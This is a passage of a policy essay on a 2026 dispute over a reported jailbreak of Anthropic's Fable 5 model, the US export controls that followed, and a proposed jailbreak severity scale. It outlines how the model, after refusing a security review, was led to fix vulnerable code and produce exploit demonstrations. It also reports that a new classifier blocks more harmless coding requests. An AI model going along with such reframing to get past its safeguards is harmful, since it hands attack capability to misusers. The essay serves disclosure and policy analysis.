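Three days later the US Commerce Department put both versions under export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Under these rules, giving a foreigner access counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, it shut off access for everyone.

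Anthropic has publicly confirmed the main dates. The account of how the jailbreak reached the White House comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies mostly on unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls officials about a jailbreak; at least five other companies also call by the next morning | Unnamed sources |
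| June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success | Unnamed official |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives | Anthropic |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic and the Commerce Secretary |
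| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for all users | Anthropic |

Amazon's role is still unclear. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the Treasury Secretary, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model. Its spokesman said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. If that is what happened here, officials approached Amazon first.

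The biggest unanswered question is when Amazon first told Anthropic about the problem. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, writes that nobody has explained this. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Amazon spoke to officials, so Anthropic can't have had long to respond unless Amazon had tested the model before its release. By comparison, the Linux developers allow embargoes of seven days, even though they dislike them.

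### The government's case

According to Axios' sources, officials argued that Anthropic had been told of a bypass and had neither fixed it nor paused access. One source complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had not dismissed the finding as isolated. Another official said the government acted against this model alone because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

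A reasonable argument supports this. Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from a model that, as Kahn notes, was the first to complete both of the simulated networks the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Someone who learns of a hole in those safeguards can't tell on the first day how serious it is. A short pause while specialists find out may do less harm than a mistake.

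Officials also had reason to doubt that a narrow bypass would stay narrow. Anthropic disclosed in its Fable 5 documentation that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But the company had also called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous to release broadly, and some critics thought it had invited the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word" when a company keeps calling its product a munition.

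The order was harder to defend than the worry behind it. It gave no specific reasons, and it took Mythos 5 away from the trusted defenders, who didn't need a jailbreak to use its abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Trump had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over military contract terms, and that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. That history makes the order hard to read as a purely technical judgement, though it doesn't show that the officials' fears were insincere.

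### The case that this was routine work

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it, and the researchers then did some manual work to produce scripts that tested the repairs. She wrote that this "is not a guardrail bypass" and considered it ordinary defensive work that every capable model should do.

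Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which Moussouris's post does not mention. The two accounts may describe the same kind of output, because a script that checks a repair often does so by trying the attack. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the test scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code. If the accounts do describe the same kind of output, the two sides were arguing about the purpose of the work as much as about what the model did.

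Anthropic's comparison with other models is its better evidence. Several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had already said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other models found these flaws without any bypass.

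This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the examples were easy. A model that reveals a simple flaw while fixing it might also reveal a difficult one that no other model could find, and this possibility presumably worried officials. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but describes no test of it on code where those abilities would have mattered.

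Few people could check either side's claims. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. Anthropic had chosen her, though she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that it was not paying her. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders wanted the model than of what Amazon had found. She sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made matters worse.

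### The repair and its cost

Moussouris predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also admits, without giving a figure, that the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore too pessimistic about a fix, at least for this exact technique, but she seems to have been right about its effect on defenders.

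The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't cover variants of the technique. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, verified it. Anthropic claims only that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led another part to restrict the model.

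Anthropic's comparison makes the repair look even stranger. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic lists among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon had obtained would have lost almost nothing, while programmers with innocent requests now lose access to the better model more often. The repair makes sense only if the technique could have achieved more on harder code, and nobody has publicly settled whether it could.

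Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The approval allowed Anthropic to redeploy the model, but it did not settle who had been right about the jailbreak either.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic said the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July the company published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10.

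The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts | Existing tools, including weaker models, already give as much |
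| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential |

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, then may use judgement to raise it but never to lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response on its own, a jailbreak with no fix in prospect, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

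Anthropic illustrates this with two cases involving Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. In the first, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the vulnerability became public and, by assumption, no other tool can find it. The capability gain is large, the other three scores count too, and the jailbreak rates as serious. In the second, the same jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell today. The model has done the same thing, but the gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

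By this reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also be CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. An official who cared about what the technique might reveal on harder code would score its capability gain higher and reach a different level. The two sides could have used the scale to find exactly where they disagreed, but not to settle who was right.

The rule against lowering a score has a similar limit. It stops a developer from reducing the score after adding up the numbers, but a developer that wants a low grade can score the finding low on the first axis instead. The draft also doesn't explain whether a grader may raise a score that the shortcut stopped at zero. Moussouris thought that no meaningful repair was possible, which would be a reason to raise the level.

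### When anyone can find the technique

Automated search raises a jailbreak's score by making it easier to find. A technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets full marks for discoverability, much as the Linux developers treat a bug found with AI as though everyone already had it. Unlike the Linux rule, Anthropic's scale allows for degrees, so a jailbreak that took an expert a month to find would score lower than one that an automated search found overnight. Tarreau wanted to make this distinction for Linux but could not put it into words.

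Confidentiality complicates the scoring when somebody finds a jailbreak with an ordinary tool and reports it privately. The jailbreak deserves full marks because it is easy to find, but zero because a trusted finder is keeping it confidential. The draft does not specify which consideration takes priority. The Linux developers decided that ease of discovery does, and that seems the better answer here too, because the next person with the same tool has not promised to keep the jailbreak confidential.

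The zero also gives finders an incentive to publish. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond, and has promised immediate action for the most severe jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if its finder posts the technique than if they keep it private. This is sensible as a measure of present danger, but impatient finders could learn that publishing gets a faster repair. Scoring a private report as if the technique might become public the next day would remove that incentive.

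Wide access to the capability, unlike wide access to the technique, makes a jailbreak less serious. If attackers can get the same help from another model without a jailbreak, the jailbreak gains them nothing, however easy it is to find. Linux rightly has no equivalent of this, because a kernel bug endangers people who run the kernel regardless of what other programs do.

But a jailbreak's severity score can fall without the danger falling. If three developers release equally capable models in the same month, each can point to the other two and grade its own jailbreaks as harmless, although an attacker now has three models to choose from. The score also depends heavily on whether a rival model counts as an available tool when it must be jailbroken first. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that needed no bypass, which is the fair test. A looser test would let a developer cite Grok 4.5 or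 Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that each model's safeguards could be broken for under $300.

Even the highest possible score for discoverability would not justify publishing the prompt, because outsiders can't repair Anthropic's model. Such a score would be a reason for the developer to fix the flaw quickly, and perhaps for the finder to set a shorter deadline.

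### Who should do the grading

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, questions whether developers can credibly own a scale that grades their own models. It recommends giving the scale to an organization such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is already drafting a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the objection is a good one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raised the same objection to the private rubrics that developers use for jailbreaks involving weapons.

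The newsletter also cites the history of CVSS as a warning. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to patch first, although the scores didn't account for whether anybody was exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected machine was. The US government has since stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS scores. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can operate a company's servers, but Anthropic's four axes don't distinguish between them.

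CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, jointly receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and close variants, test them on models across the industry, and judge their severity. Its four axes of severity overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. The government would then choose a proportionate response, ranging from a patch to identity checks for users to cutting off public access.

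Neither side is known to have tested variants on many models before June 12. A standing team could perhaps have done a first version of that testing in a few days. The agencies might also know things about attackers that no company does. But in June the government was a party to the dispute and had a political quarrel of its own. CNAS also proposes that the agencies authorise public disclosure, so a finder might have to wait for permission from officials who have reasons to stay quiet. Project Zero sets deadlines to prevent such open-ended waits.

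The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, has since taken up the work. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the forum's proposal for a CVSS-style rating was public on November 10. The proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A shared rating is better than one for each company, but the forum's members are the companies whose models it would grade. It would help if whichever body keeps the scale published the comparison behind each capability score, so that outsiders could repeat it.

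### Developer, rival or government

Someone who finds a flaw in a hosted model can report it to the developer, who alone can repair it. But the developer may disagree about how serious the flaw is, as Anthropic did, and the finder then has little recourse. Anthropic has since opened its cyber channel to anyone and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels. These changes may bring faster replies, but Anthropic can still reject a report.

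Reporting a jailbreak to another company is useful if that company's model may have the same weakness. A rival can also easily measure the capability gain by putting the same request to its own model, but it benefits if the jailbreak is rated as serious. Axios does not name the five companies that called the White House alongside Amazon, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them competed with Anthropic. Amazon's motives are puzzling because it is a major investor in Anthropic and would seem to benefit from a lenient rating.

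Governments can force a developer to act, and this one did so within a day. But its response was far less targeted than a repair, and if Amazon wanted only a patch, it had no control over what followed. Export controls have applied to defenders before. Moussouris recalls that a 2013 international agreement to control "intrusion software" was so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure, and that she and others spent years negotiating exemptions.

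A finder's access to officials also matters. The FBI showed no interest when Kuszmar brought it a jailbreak in 2024, whereas Amazon's report reached the White House overnight. An independent finder should not expect the same reception as Amazon, and a developer might reasonably fear that any large customer can now get the developer's product withdrawn over a minor finding. That fear could make developers take reports more seriously, or make them less willing to let outsiders test their models.

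Reporting a jailbreak to the developer is also less separate from reporting it to the government than it was. Anthropic has promised to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test its fixes, and give them its reports on misuse before publication. Anyone who sends Anthropic a serious jailbreak can now expect the government to learn of it, which may discourage foreign researchers or people who want to stay anonymous.

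Whoever receives the report, the finder can make a dispute like this one less likely by including from the start how weaker models respond to the same request and whether the technique still works on a harder problem. Amazon's researchers did part of this by testing their requests on Opus as well as on Fable 5 and Mythos. A private test on difficult code, done with Anthropic's help, would have addressed the question the two sides disagreed on.
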